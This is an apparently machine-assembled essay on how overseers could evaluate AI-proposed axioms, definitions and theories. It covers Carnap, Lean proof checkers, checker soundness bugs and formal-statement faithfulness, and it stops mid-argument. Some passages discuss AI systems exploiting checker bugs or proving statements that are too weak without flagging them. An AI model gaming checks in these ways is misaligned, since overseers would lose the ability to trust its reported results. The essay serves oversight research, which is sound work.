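# How overseers could judge AI-proposed frameworks that existing ones cannot check

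## New frameworks and the limits of checking

A framework is a language together with its definitions, basic assumptions and rules for what counts as evidence. School arithmetic, set theory and Newtonian mechanics are all frameworks. People who share a framework can usually settle a disagreement by calculating, proving or measuring, because they agree beforehand on what would settle it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good deal of this kind of work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He released the proof as code for Lean, a proof assistant, or program that checks every step of a formally written proof. Within a day, others had confirmed that the proof was correct.

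They could do so because the question was old and everyone agreed on the rules. An AI system could also propose something for which there are no agreed rules: a new axiom, a new definition, or a theory with its own account of what counts as evidence. The overseer, the person or institution that must decide what to do with the proposal, can accept it, use it without committing to it, shelve it or reject it. But the overseer cannot check whether it is correct in terms that people already accept.

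### Claims inside a framework and the framework itself

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) draws the distinction that is central to this problem. Carnap observed that when people want to talk about a new kind of thing, they add expressions to their language and set rules for using them. He called the result a linguistic framework. The framework for the natural numbers needs numerals such as "five", the general term "number", words for properties and relations such as "prime" and "greater than", and variables for saying that something holds of every number or of some number.

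Once the rules are in place, someone can ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred and work out the answer (101 is one). Carnap called such questions internal. Whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk is also internal, within the framework of ordinary observable things, and one answers it by looking. He called a question about the whole framework, such as whether numbers really exist, external. Taken as an internal question, it is trivial, because five is a number and so there are numbers. Philosophers who argue about it at length must mean something else, but Carnap thought they had never explained what in terms anyone could assess. On his account, the only serious question left is whether to adopt the new way of speaking. That is a decision, so it is neither true nor false, and one can judge it only as "more or less expedient, fruitful, conducive to the aim"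 of the language.

Facts still bear on the decision to adopt a framework. Physicists use real numbers as coordinates for points in space and time, although the result of any measurement is a rational number, or fraction. They could use fractions alone without contradicting any experiment, but they would lose ordinary geometry, in which the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has the irrational length √2, and their calculations would become far more complicated. Observation weighs more heavily on the choice of three spatial coordinates. Carnap remarked that four coordinates might be advisable if someone confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that balls move out of sealed boxes, as people have alleged happens at spiritualist séances. How well a framework serves its purpose is an empirical question, but one of degree.

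Many philosophers think the distinction failed. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, traces that view largely to W. V. Quine, who saw no sharp boundary between accepting the structure of a language and accepting an assertion made in it. Scholars also disagree about what Carnap meant by a framework. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Matti Eklund's reading, on which a framework is simply a natural language such as English. Even if the boundary is blurred, an overseer can still distinguish in practice between a proposal that the existing rules of evidence can settle and one that would change those rules. Carnap noted that Quine himself recommended "tolerance and an experimental spirit" in choosing between languages. That is good advice when mistakes are minor and reversible, but it is harder to follow when people would rely on the new framework to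 decide whether a machine is safe.

### Four ways to escape a check

People who complain that a proposal "cannot be checked" may mean any of four problems, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

Mathematicians have shown that some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the accepted axioms. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor counted two sets as the same size when their members can be paired off one to one. In 1874 he showed that no such pairing exists between the natural numbers and the real numbers (the points on a line), so infinite sets come in more than one size. The continuum hypothesis is that no set of real numbers has a size between those two. Neither Cantor nor David Hilbert, who put it first on his list of problems for the twentieth century, could prove or refute it.

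The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* explains why they failed. The standard axioms of set theory, called ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), are a short list of assumptions about which sets exist, and nearly all ordinary mathematics follows from them. In 1938 Kurt Gödel showed that if ZFC is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it, then ZFC together with the continuum hypothesis is consistent too. He found, inside the universe of sets that ZFC describes, a smaller universe that also obeys ZFC and in which the hypothesis holds. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed, on the same assumption, that ZFC is also consistent with the negation of the hypothesis, by extending a universe of sets to a larger one in which the hypothesis fails. So nobody can prove or refute the hypothesis from ZFC, and logicians call such a statement independent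 of the axioms.

An unsolved problem may still be solvable from assumptions that mathematicians already accept, as the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be after 167 years. The continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC, so neither humans nor machines can prove or disprove it from those axioms unless they are contradictory. Settling it would take a new axiom, and mathematicians disagree about whether a new axiom could be right. Pluralists such as Cohen held that the question has no answer, because one may add either the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC and neither extension is the correct one. Gödel held that the present axioms capture too little of the truth about sets and that mathematicians should find better ones. For him, an axiom could be convenient and fruitful but still false. Carnap's account is closer to the pluralists' because it treats choosing an axiom as choosing a language,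 so using his vocabulary means taking a side in this dispute.

A second difficulty is that the old language may be unable to express the new idea. In Königsberg, seven bridges joined four pieces of land, and people wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, by Asvin G., explains that people who thought in terms of routes could only try one after another, and each failure taught them almost nothing about the rest. Leonhard Euler counted bridges instead. A walker who enters a piece of land in the middle of the walk must also leave it, so every piece except the first and the last needs an even number of bridges. All four pieces in Königsberg had an odd number (one had five and the others had three each), so no such walk exists. The number Euler counted, now called the degree of a vertex, settles every puzzle of this type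 in seconds. Asvin G. calls an idea like this an explicit concept, which adds a new move to the language, whereas an implicit concept, such as a chess player's sense of danger, only helps the solver choose among existing moves.

Königsberg is a mild case, though, because a patient sceptic could have confirmed Euler's answer without learning his concept, by trying all 5,040 orders in which the seven bridges can be crossed. Trying routes would not have explained why the answer was right or given the rule that covers every other city. Carnap's example of the coordinates is stricter, because in a language whose only numbers are fractions, no number gives the length of the diagonal.

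An argument can also be too long for a person to check. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines, and someone reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need sixteen years to finish it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that several independently written programs have checked the proof, and they certify it as correct. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who trusts the computer because it is "way pickier than I am" but says he does not yet understand the proof. The new ideas in it still need to be explained. But the proof rests only on Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users had already built, so accepting the theorem does not require adopting a new framework.

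The last difficulty is that experiment and formal proof may both be irrelevant to a dispute over a framework. Carnap imagined two philosophers who agree on all of arithmetic but disagree about whether numbers are real entities. He could think of no evidence that both would regard as relevant, and he concluded that they had no genuine question between them until they could name some. The continuum hypothesis has been proved independent of the standard axioms of set theory, but no comparable theorem shows that the philosophers' dispute is beyond proof. Even an overseer who rejects Carnap's conclusion can ask any proposer to name a result that supporters and opponents of the framework would both accept as counting for or against it.

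### What oversight of AI relies on

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding good answers, so a person or another program has to tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot judge directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the aim as accurate supervision during training, even on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify. The best-known method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.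 The field has made progress in limited settings, but according to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

These methods generally rely on checking being easier than producing. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. If most work is like this, a weaker judge can supervise a stronger worker. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, listed the principle among his reasons in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) and said it also applies to alignment research. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he called it a common theme of scalable oversight methods. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says these methods are viable only if verification is easier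 than generation.

Checking a solution is easier than finding one for many tasks, but not for others. Much of the principle's appeal comes from problems where anyone can write down in advance what a solution must satisfy. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, and most believe that some of these problems are slow to solve. That doesn't imply that checking is easier than solving for tasks outside NP.

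Existing ways of checking solutions are a poor fit for a new framework, because the framework changes the conditions that a solution has to satisfy. Suppose someone invents a puzzle with new rules. Checking a filled grid against those rules is as easy as before, but it does not help decide whether the rules are good. Carter makes a related point about chess in *The Legibility Problem*. People trust chess engines whose moves they cannot follow, because the engines win, and even the strongest engine cannot change how the pieces move. An AI scientist, however, could change the core concepts people use to describe the world, and there might then be no agreed way to judge its success.

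Judging a proposal can be harder than producing it, the reverse of the usual case. Writing down a new axiom may take one line. Gödel proposed large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain very large infinite sets exist, as candidates for settling the continuum hypothesis. Over some thirty years, set theorists found that these axioms answer many questions that ZFC leaves open, but that the standard ones cannot settle the continuum hypothesis.

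Nobody yet has a good test of whether AI systems produce useful frameworks. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that had been solved but not published, and had thirty expert referees grade the proofs. Seven of the problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor corrections. The organisers consider finding the right definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving things, but they tested only proofs because they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure the other work. The scores date from June 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis five months later made them look old, but AI systems' improvement at proving things does not give overseers a way to measure how well they find frameworks.

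### Three sample proposals

The difficulties are easier to weigh with particular proposals in view. The following three are invented.

In Proposal A, an AI system suggests adding to ZFC an axiom about infinite sets that nobody has considered before, and uses it to settle the continuum hypothesis and a dozen other questions that ZFC leaves open. A proof assistant can confirm every derivation but not the axiom itself, and a rival axiom that gives the opposite answers might pass the same test.

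Proposal B is a new definition. The system describes a kind of mathematical object that nobody has studied and supplies four hundred theorems about it, all checked in Lean, so the theorems are not in doubt. Experts in Lean and number theory who vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could compare it with a question that mathematicians had been asking since 1859, but no one has ever asked a question about the objects in B. The overseer has to judge whether the definition is worth having and, if the system claims that it captures some familiar notion, whether it does.

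Proposal C is a theory of when a trained AI system is safe. It defines a property of neural networks, gives a procedure for measuring it, and includes an argument that a network with this property will not turn against its operators, even in circumstances that no test can reproduce. Experiments can test parts of the theory but cannot settle whether it is true, because nobody can stage the circumstances that matter most. A formal proof would cover only a mathematical model of the network and its surroundings. Joe Carlsmith, in *can we safely automate alignment research*, expects conceptual work of this sort to be harder to evaluate than empirical work, because "humans think about it" is a comparatively weak method of evaluation. He also thinks that automated empirical research could do much to test and improve other ways of evaluating conceptual work.

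C resembles the quarrel about numbers in that supporters and critics may not agree on what would count as evidence. But it would be a mistake to dismiss C as Carnap dismissed that quarrel, because whether a network harms anyone is a matter of fact, regardless of what people can find out in advance. An operator who sets C aside must also still decide whether to switch the system on, whereas the two philosophers can keep doing arithmetic without ever settling their question.

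## What a proof checker settles and what it leaves to people

Proposals A and B both come with proofs, so an overseer would naturally start by running them through a proof assistant. Mathematicians did this often in 2026 and found that a computer can determine whether a proof is valid even when it is too long for anyone to read, but that people still have to work out what it proves.

### How a proof assistant works

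*Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that Lean uses a formal language called the Calculus of Inductive Constructions. In this language, a statement works like a specification, and a proof is an expression that meets it. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A small program called the kernel works out which specification an expression meets and compares it with the statement. The rest of Lean helps people and machines write these expressions. A mistake there doesn't get a wrong proof accepted, because the kernel rejects any expression that doesn't match the statement, whether a mathematician or an AI model wrote it.

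Users can add definitions and axioms. A definition names something the language can already express, such as a whole number with exactly two divisors. An axiom is a statement that the user declares true without proof. The kernel checks that it is grammatical and then treats it as proved. Lean comes with three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another is a version of the axiom of choice, and the last lets mathematicians treat related objects as one.

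Any Lean user can declare additional axioms. One user could declare the continuum hypothesis and another its negation, and Lean would accept whatever each of them derived. A user who declared both could prove that 0 = 1, and Lean would accept that too. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, but it cannot evaluate any of them, including the one in Proposal A. The AI system behind A could avoid declaring its axiom by starting each theorem with "if the axiom holds", but that would not change what the overseer knows. Checking the proofs one by one also does not show whether the axiom is consistent with the others.

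### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The serious ones are soundness bugs, which let it accept a proof of something false. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that for years people found very few of them. Then AI models became good at finding bugs, and some people began to worry that a model told to prove a theorem might exploit one instead.

On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect Comparator, a tool people already use when they suspect a proof is dishonest. Comparator keeps such programs apart from the kernel and confirms that the proof is of the statement they asked for.

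Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Mathematicians believe that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Kumar's proof exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled one kind of definition, so it did not refute the conjecture. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later, according to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

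Comparator gave no protection this time, and neither did nanoda, an independently written checker that people use for a second opinion. The Lean release notes explain that nanoda's bug was a different one, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Running several checkers is a good defence against accidents, because independent programs are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place, but it is weaker against someone looking for a proof that all of them will wrongly accept.

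A better remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Mario Carneiro has spent years on this with a checker called lean4lean, and by 2024 the work had exposed one soundness bug. Breitner wanted something sooner, so on 30 July he and Claude started on a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. Whenever it simplified an expression, it had to prove that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. It could handle a good part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. Breitner then built con-leche, which comes with a single proof that the program never accepts a false theorem. That proof is only as reliable as the axioms of set theory, which it assumes.

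Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But an overseer cannot count on this continuing, and the effort of running the checks is small compared with the harm of accepting a false theorem.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Con-leche was ready just in time for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, the proof has 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes what people had confirmed by the morning of 22 November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented the checks on a public page, and volunteers from the Lean community ran their own. The whole archive compiled. Its copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, so nobody had changed a definition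 there, and its five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's own checker accepted every file. An exported copy of the proof also passed nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, another checker with a proof of its own correctness.

Some of the longest runs were still going that morning, but Sutherland already put the chance that anything was wrong at "approximately zero". On 25 November Luke Sernau, also of Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Sutherland checked that too.

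None of these programs can tell whether the theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis. For that, someone has to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* prints everything a person needs to read, which comes to nineteen lines, or twenty-four with the list of axioms. The most important part is Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which existed long before the proof. It concerns the zeta function, written ζ, whose inputs are complex numbers. Each complex number s has two coordinates, and the first is its real part, Re(s). In ordinary notation, the definition is:

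If ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6 or any further negative even number, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = ½.

The first exception covers the negative even numbers, where zeta is always zero. Mathematicians have always set these "trivial zeros" aside, and without the exception, s = −2 would be a counterexample. The second exception, s = 1, comes from how Lean handles functions. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and the construction that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll wrote for Mathlib gives about −0.977 there. Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis left this exception out, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Because the value is not 0, Lean can prove that the versions with and without the exception are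 equivalent.

The release also proves the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Here Alpöge had to supply the statements, and their exact wording matters. Some of these functions have zeros with real part 0. The statement excludes them by requiring the real part to be greater than 0, and it would be false if it required only "at least 0". Maier adds that mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions, which this proof does not cover.

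Accepting the theorem required no new framework, and finding the proof seems not to have required one either. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that solving such a problem would probably take either a new kind of mathematics or a link between fields that nobody had joined before. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. Zador used Claude to map five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI and three by humans, onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof ranged most widely, with steps covering the equivalent of 12 fields and 29% of the links between steps joining different fields. This result fits Tao's second possibility better than his first, though the sorting was automatic and rough, and a count of links cannot show whether the connections were new.

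### Whether the theorem is the one announced

A formal statement is faithful if it means what people take the announced claim to mean. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because Mathlib already had a well-studied definition of it. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean could look right but be false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

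That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the statement and someone would eventually ask why. The same goes for a missing exception in the Riemann hypothesis. Making a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the formal hypothesis had covered only zeros with real part greater than 1. Zeta has no zeros there, so the theorem would be true and have a short proof that every checker would accept. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs would have no reason to point out the mistake.

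When a statement needs many new definitions, few people will read them all. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, including the "sporadic" ones that fit no general pattern. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the proof's length at about 43.1 million lines. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, according to the Xena blog, whose author had not, by mid-November, met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. The author considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

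If a programmer formalizing the classification of finite simple groups defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, a proof would not reveal a definition so loose that it let in groups that don't belong.

Sometimes the Lean code does not cover a paper's main claim. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone told only that the paper had been "checked in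 Lean" would wrongly think that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

Definitions can also bring in a whole framework without any new axioms. In *New Member*, a July 2025 post on the Lean community's forum, Washburn (2025) announced a solution to a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory in 9,250 lines of Lean, with no declared axioms and no gaps. About 4,000 of those lines set up "Recognition Science", Washburn's own framework. The final theorem is that an object exists with a property called is_pure_su3_ym. A checker can confirm that such an object exists, but whether it has anything to do with Yang–Mills theory depends on how Washburn defined the property. So an overseer who finds no new axioms still has to read the definitions.

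### The Yang–Mills committee

In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the type of theory that physicists now use for every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists get excellent predictions from it using approximations and simulations. But as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains, nobody had proved that the full quantum theory, without the approximations, makes mathematical sense. Such a proof is the first half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The blogger had not expected AI to solve it soon, because the difficulty seemed partly social. Specialists disagreed about assumptions, and one person might be sure of having solved the problem while another found the solution completely unsatisfactory.

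On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. It gave the proof to David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about the theory, and Gross formed a committee with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The proof divides spacetime into a grid of tiny cells, defines the theory on the grid and then shrinks the cells towards zero. Earlier attempts had run into serious trouble at that last step, according to *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026).

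The committee spent most of its effort on the theorem's statement. In a 3 November progress report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking whether the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They confirmed the result a week later. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

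The members did not explain in that statement what the first theorem lacked or what they had added. A theorem of this kind can be too weak if it proves only that some theory satisfies the general axioms for quantum field theories. Mathematicians have known for decades that a theory of particles that never interact satisfies those axioms. The proof also has to connect the theory to the equations of Yang and Mills, a requirement that Jaffe and Edward Witten included in the official description of the prize problem. At very short distances, for example, the theory has to agree with what physicists already calculate by approximate methods.

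The committee's approval covers less than the announcement did. The other half of the prize problem is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for any excitation above empty space, and nobody has done that. Antipov also reports that the proof does not show that the theory extends to infinite space in only one way. The proof covers "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter, and the committee had not yet assessed OpenAI's further claim about the theory of quarks.

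The members used OpenAI's own Astra model to study the code, and they admitted that they still did not fully understand the proof. They could judge it anyway because they knew in detail what Yang–Mills theory should look like. Physicists had calculated with the theory for seventy years, so the members had many known results to test a construction against. A committee would have no such results for a theory that an AI system invented.

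### Testing a definition

Much of what the committee did also works for other definitions, including the one in Proposal B. An overseer should first find out whether anything satisfies the definition. If nothing does, every statement of the form "all such objects have property P" is automatically true, and so is the statement that they all lack P. Lean would accept proofs of both. All four hundred theorems in B could be true only for this reason, so the overseer should ask for an example of the object, constructed and checked in Lean.

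One example may not be enough. Suppose someone studies functions f for which the difference between f(x) and f(y) is never more than (x − y)². Any constant function qualifies, so the definition is not empty. But dividing by the distance between x and y shows that the average slope between two points is never more than the distance between them. The slope shrinks to zero as the points move together, so only constant functions satisfy the definition, and any theory of these functions would apply only to constants. The overseer of B should ask for several examples that differ in ways that matter to the theorems.

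A definition meant to capture a familiar idea should include the known cases and exclude the known non-cases. Suppose the AI system claims that B explains what it means for an endless sequence of 0s and 1s to be random. A sequence from fair coin flips should almost always qualify, and the sequence 010101… should not. A definition that only required 0s and 1s to be equally common in the long run would be too weak, because it would include 010101… along with the coin flips. OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem had a similar weakness.

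Experts can also ask whether the definition supports the theorems they need. Some mathematicians used to count 1 as a prime number. But if 1 is prime, 6 can be written as a product of primes as both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem that every number breaks down into primes in only one way is false. Mathematicians wanted to keep that theorem, so they excluded 1. Because experts may change which cases count in order to keep a theorem, the list of known cases should be open to revision.

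A few tests can sometimes identify an object completely. For s with real part greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and there is only one way to extend it smoothly (in the sense used for complex functions) to every other point except 1. Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta function agrees with the sum and is smooth in this sense. A sceptic who knows this can be sure that Mathlib's function is the right one, apart from the arbitrary value at 1, without reading how Loeffler and Stoll built it. A proposer who can supply a result like this for a new definition saves the overseer a lot of work.

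These tests would help most if B were meant to capture randomness or some other familiar idea. Otherwise, there would be no known cases that the definition must include or exclude, and experts might have no particular theorems to demand. The overseer could still establish that the objects exist and are not all trivial, but not that anyone should study them. Where tests are possible, the overseer or independent experts should write them, preferably before seeing the definition. Even a proposer acting in good faith can choose a test that is too weak. The Yang–Mills committee noticed this problem only because its members asked what the theorem should have said.

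## What consistency guarantees

Lean accepts the axiom in Proposal A without proof, so an overseer needs another way to judge it. At a minimum, a new axiom should not contradict the old ones. For certain statements about numbers, this consistency is all an overseer needs to know, but it settles very little for most others, including the continuum hypothesis.

A theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms. Suppose a theory proves both P and not-P, and let Q be any statement in its language, such as 0 = 1. Since the theory proves P, it also proves "P or Q". Together with not-P, this implies Q. An inconsistent theory therefore proves every statement in its language, so a proof in it is no evidence that the statement is true.

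Logicians can rarely show outright that a theory is consistent. They usually show that it is consistent if another theory is, which is called relative consistency. Gödel's and Cohen's results about the continuum hypothesis, for example, both assume that ZFC is consistent. Relative consistency also lets logicians rank theories by consistency strength. One theory is stronger than another if its consistency implies the other's, but not the reverse. ZFC is stronger than Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Large cardinal axioms reach to the top of the known ranking, and set theorists use them to measure how strong other theories are, as *Compactness beyond choice and HOD* (2026) explains.

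A conservative extension is a larger theory that proves nothing new in the language of the smaller one, though it may have extra vocabulary and much shorter proofs. If the smaller theory is consistent, so is the extension, because a contradiction would let the extension prove 0 = 1, and the smaller theory would then prove it too.

### Frege and Hilbert

In 1899 David Hilbert published a new set of axioms for geometry and a proof that they were consistent. He treated a "point" as a pair of numbers and a "line" as the numbers that fix its equation, so any contradiction in the geometry would also be a contradiction in arithmetic. The logician Gottlob Frege objected by letter, and *On consistency and existence in mathematics* (Dean, 2020) quotes their exchange. Frege held that axioms were truths about space known by intuition. Since true statements cannot contradict one another, he saw no need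 for a consistency proof. Hilbert replied that he had always said the exact reverse, that if the axioms do not contradict one another, they are true and the things they define exist. He called consistency "the criterion of truth and existence."

Frege also thought that Hilbert had changed the subject, since a proof about pairs of numbers is not a proof about points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (2007) illustrates the worry with an example that neither man used. The sentences "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream" are both true if "Jones" stands for the number 7, "had a nightmare" for being prime and "had a dream" for being greater than 12. By Hilbert's method, they are therefore consistent. But a nightmare is a dream, so the sentences can't both be true in their ordinary sense. Hilbert's method detects only the conflicts that the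 axioms spell out, so it misses any that depend on what the words mean.

Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 partly vindicated Hilbert. It applies to first-order axioms, which generalise about objects but not about properties of objects. If such axioms are consistent, they have a model, a collection of objects for which they are all true, but it may not be the one their proposer had in mind. Hilbert had told Frege that "every equation has a root" is true as soon as one can add it to the axioms of arithmetic without contradiction. Dean points out that the statement is true for the complex numbers but false for the real numbers, where x² = −1 has no solution.

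### Hilbert's programme and Gödel's second theorem

In the 1920s Hilbert found a more ambitious use for consistency. Critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer rejected much of the standard reasoning about infinite collections, and Hilbert wanted to defend it by methods they would accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he began with finitary reasoning, which deals only with objects a person can survey completely, such as rows of strokes. Anyone can see that joining 11 to 111 gives the same row as joining 111 to 11. He called statements "real" if people can verify them by such calculations, and he called all others "ideal", including every statement about infinite sets.

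Mathematicians had used ideal methods long before Hilbert. In the sixteenth century, algebraists solved x³ = 15x + 4 with a formula that uses the square root of −121 and gives x = 4. Someone who thinks that negative numbers have no square roots can still check the answer, because 64 = 60 + 4. Hilbert wanted a proof that such methods always give correct results. According to Detlefsen (1998), in *Hilbert's formalism*, this requires that ideal reasoning never prove anything that contradicts what real methods can establish. Hilbert expected a finitary consistency proof to show that ideal reasoning meets this requirement. A derivation is a finite string of symbols, so consistency, the claim that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, is about objects that people can survey.

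By 1928 Hilbert believed that his colleagues had proved number theory consistent and that they needed only one elementary lemma to do the same for analysis, the theory behind calculus. Two years later, at a conference in Königsberg, Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem: any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some statements about numbers neither proved nor refuted. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, soon deduced that no such theory can prove its own consistency, a second theorem that Gödel had already found.

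The argument uses numbers as codes for formulas and derivations, so statements about numbers can also describe proofs. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when no number codes a proof of G. If the theory proved G, that proof would have a code, and the theory could also prove this by calculation, which would refute G. A consistent theory therefore does not prove G. This reasoning can be carried out within the theory, so the theory proves "if this theory is consistent, then G". If a consistent theory also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do.

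This stops Hilbert's programme in its original form. All the finitary methods his group had used can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, so a finitary proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent would become a proof inside Peano arithmetic itself. No such proof exists if the axioms are consistent. Proving that set theory is consistent would be harder still. Set theory is also not a conservative extension of Peano arithmetic, because it proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Detlefsen defends Hilbert on this last point by arguing that ideal methods may prove new real statements as long as they prove no false ones.

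Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent in 1936, but he had to use a form of induction that goes beyond its axioms. Every consistency proof needs an extra assumption of this kind, and an overseer who receives a proof from an AI system should look for it. If the system claims to have proved a theory consistent using only that theory's own axioms, either the theory is inconsistent or the formal statement does not mean what it appears to mean. The second can happen with an unusual definition of "provable" due to J. Barkley Rosser, which lets a theory prove a sentence that appears to state the theory's own consistency.

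### The guarantee for universal statements

Part of Hilbert's idea still holds. Let T be a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let P be a property that a computer can check for any given number. If T proves "every number has property P", then every number does have it.

To see why, suppose some number, say 4,001, lacks P. A computer could check this in finitely many steps, and T can reproduce the calculation, so T proves "4,001 lacks P". But T also proves that every number has P, including 4,001. T is therefore inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that it is consistent. T needs very little arithmetic to reproduce such calculations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms, can already refute any false statement of this form.

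The argument does not require T's axioms to be true. They could describe infinite sets that do not exist, or concepts no human understands, and the conclusion about numbers would still hold. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem covers every choice of four numbers a, b, c and n, and a computer can check any one choice. If an AI system had proved it from a bizarre new axiom, an overseer could have accepted the theorem by believing only that the axiom was consistent with ordinary arithmetic.

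The Riemann hypothesis does not look like a statement of this kind, because it concerns complex numbers. But Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. For each n, let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide n, and let H(n) be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n from 1 upwards,

σ(n) ≤ H(n) + e^H(n) × ln H(n).

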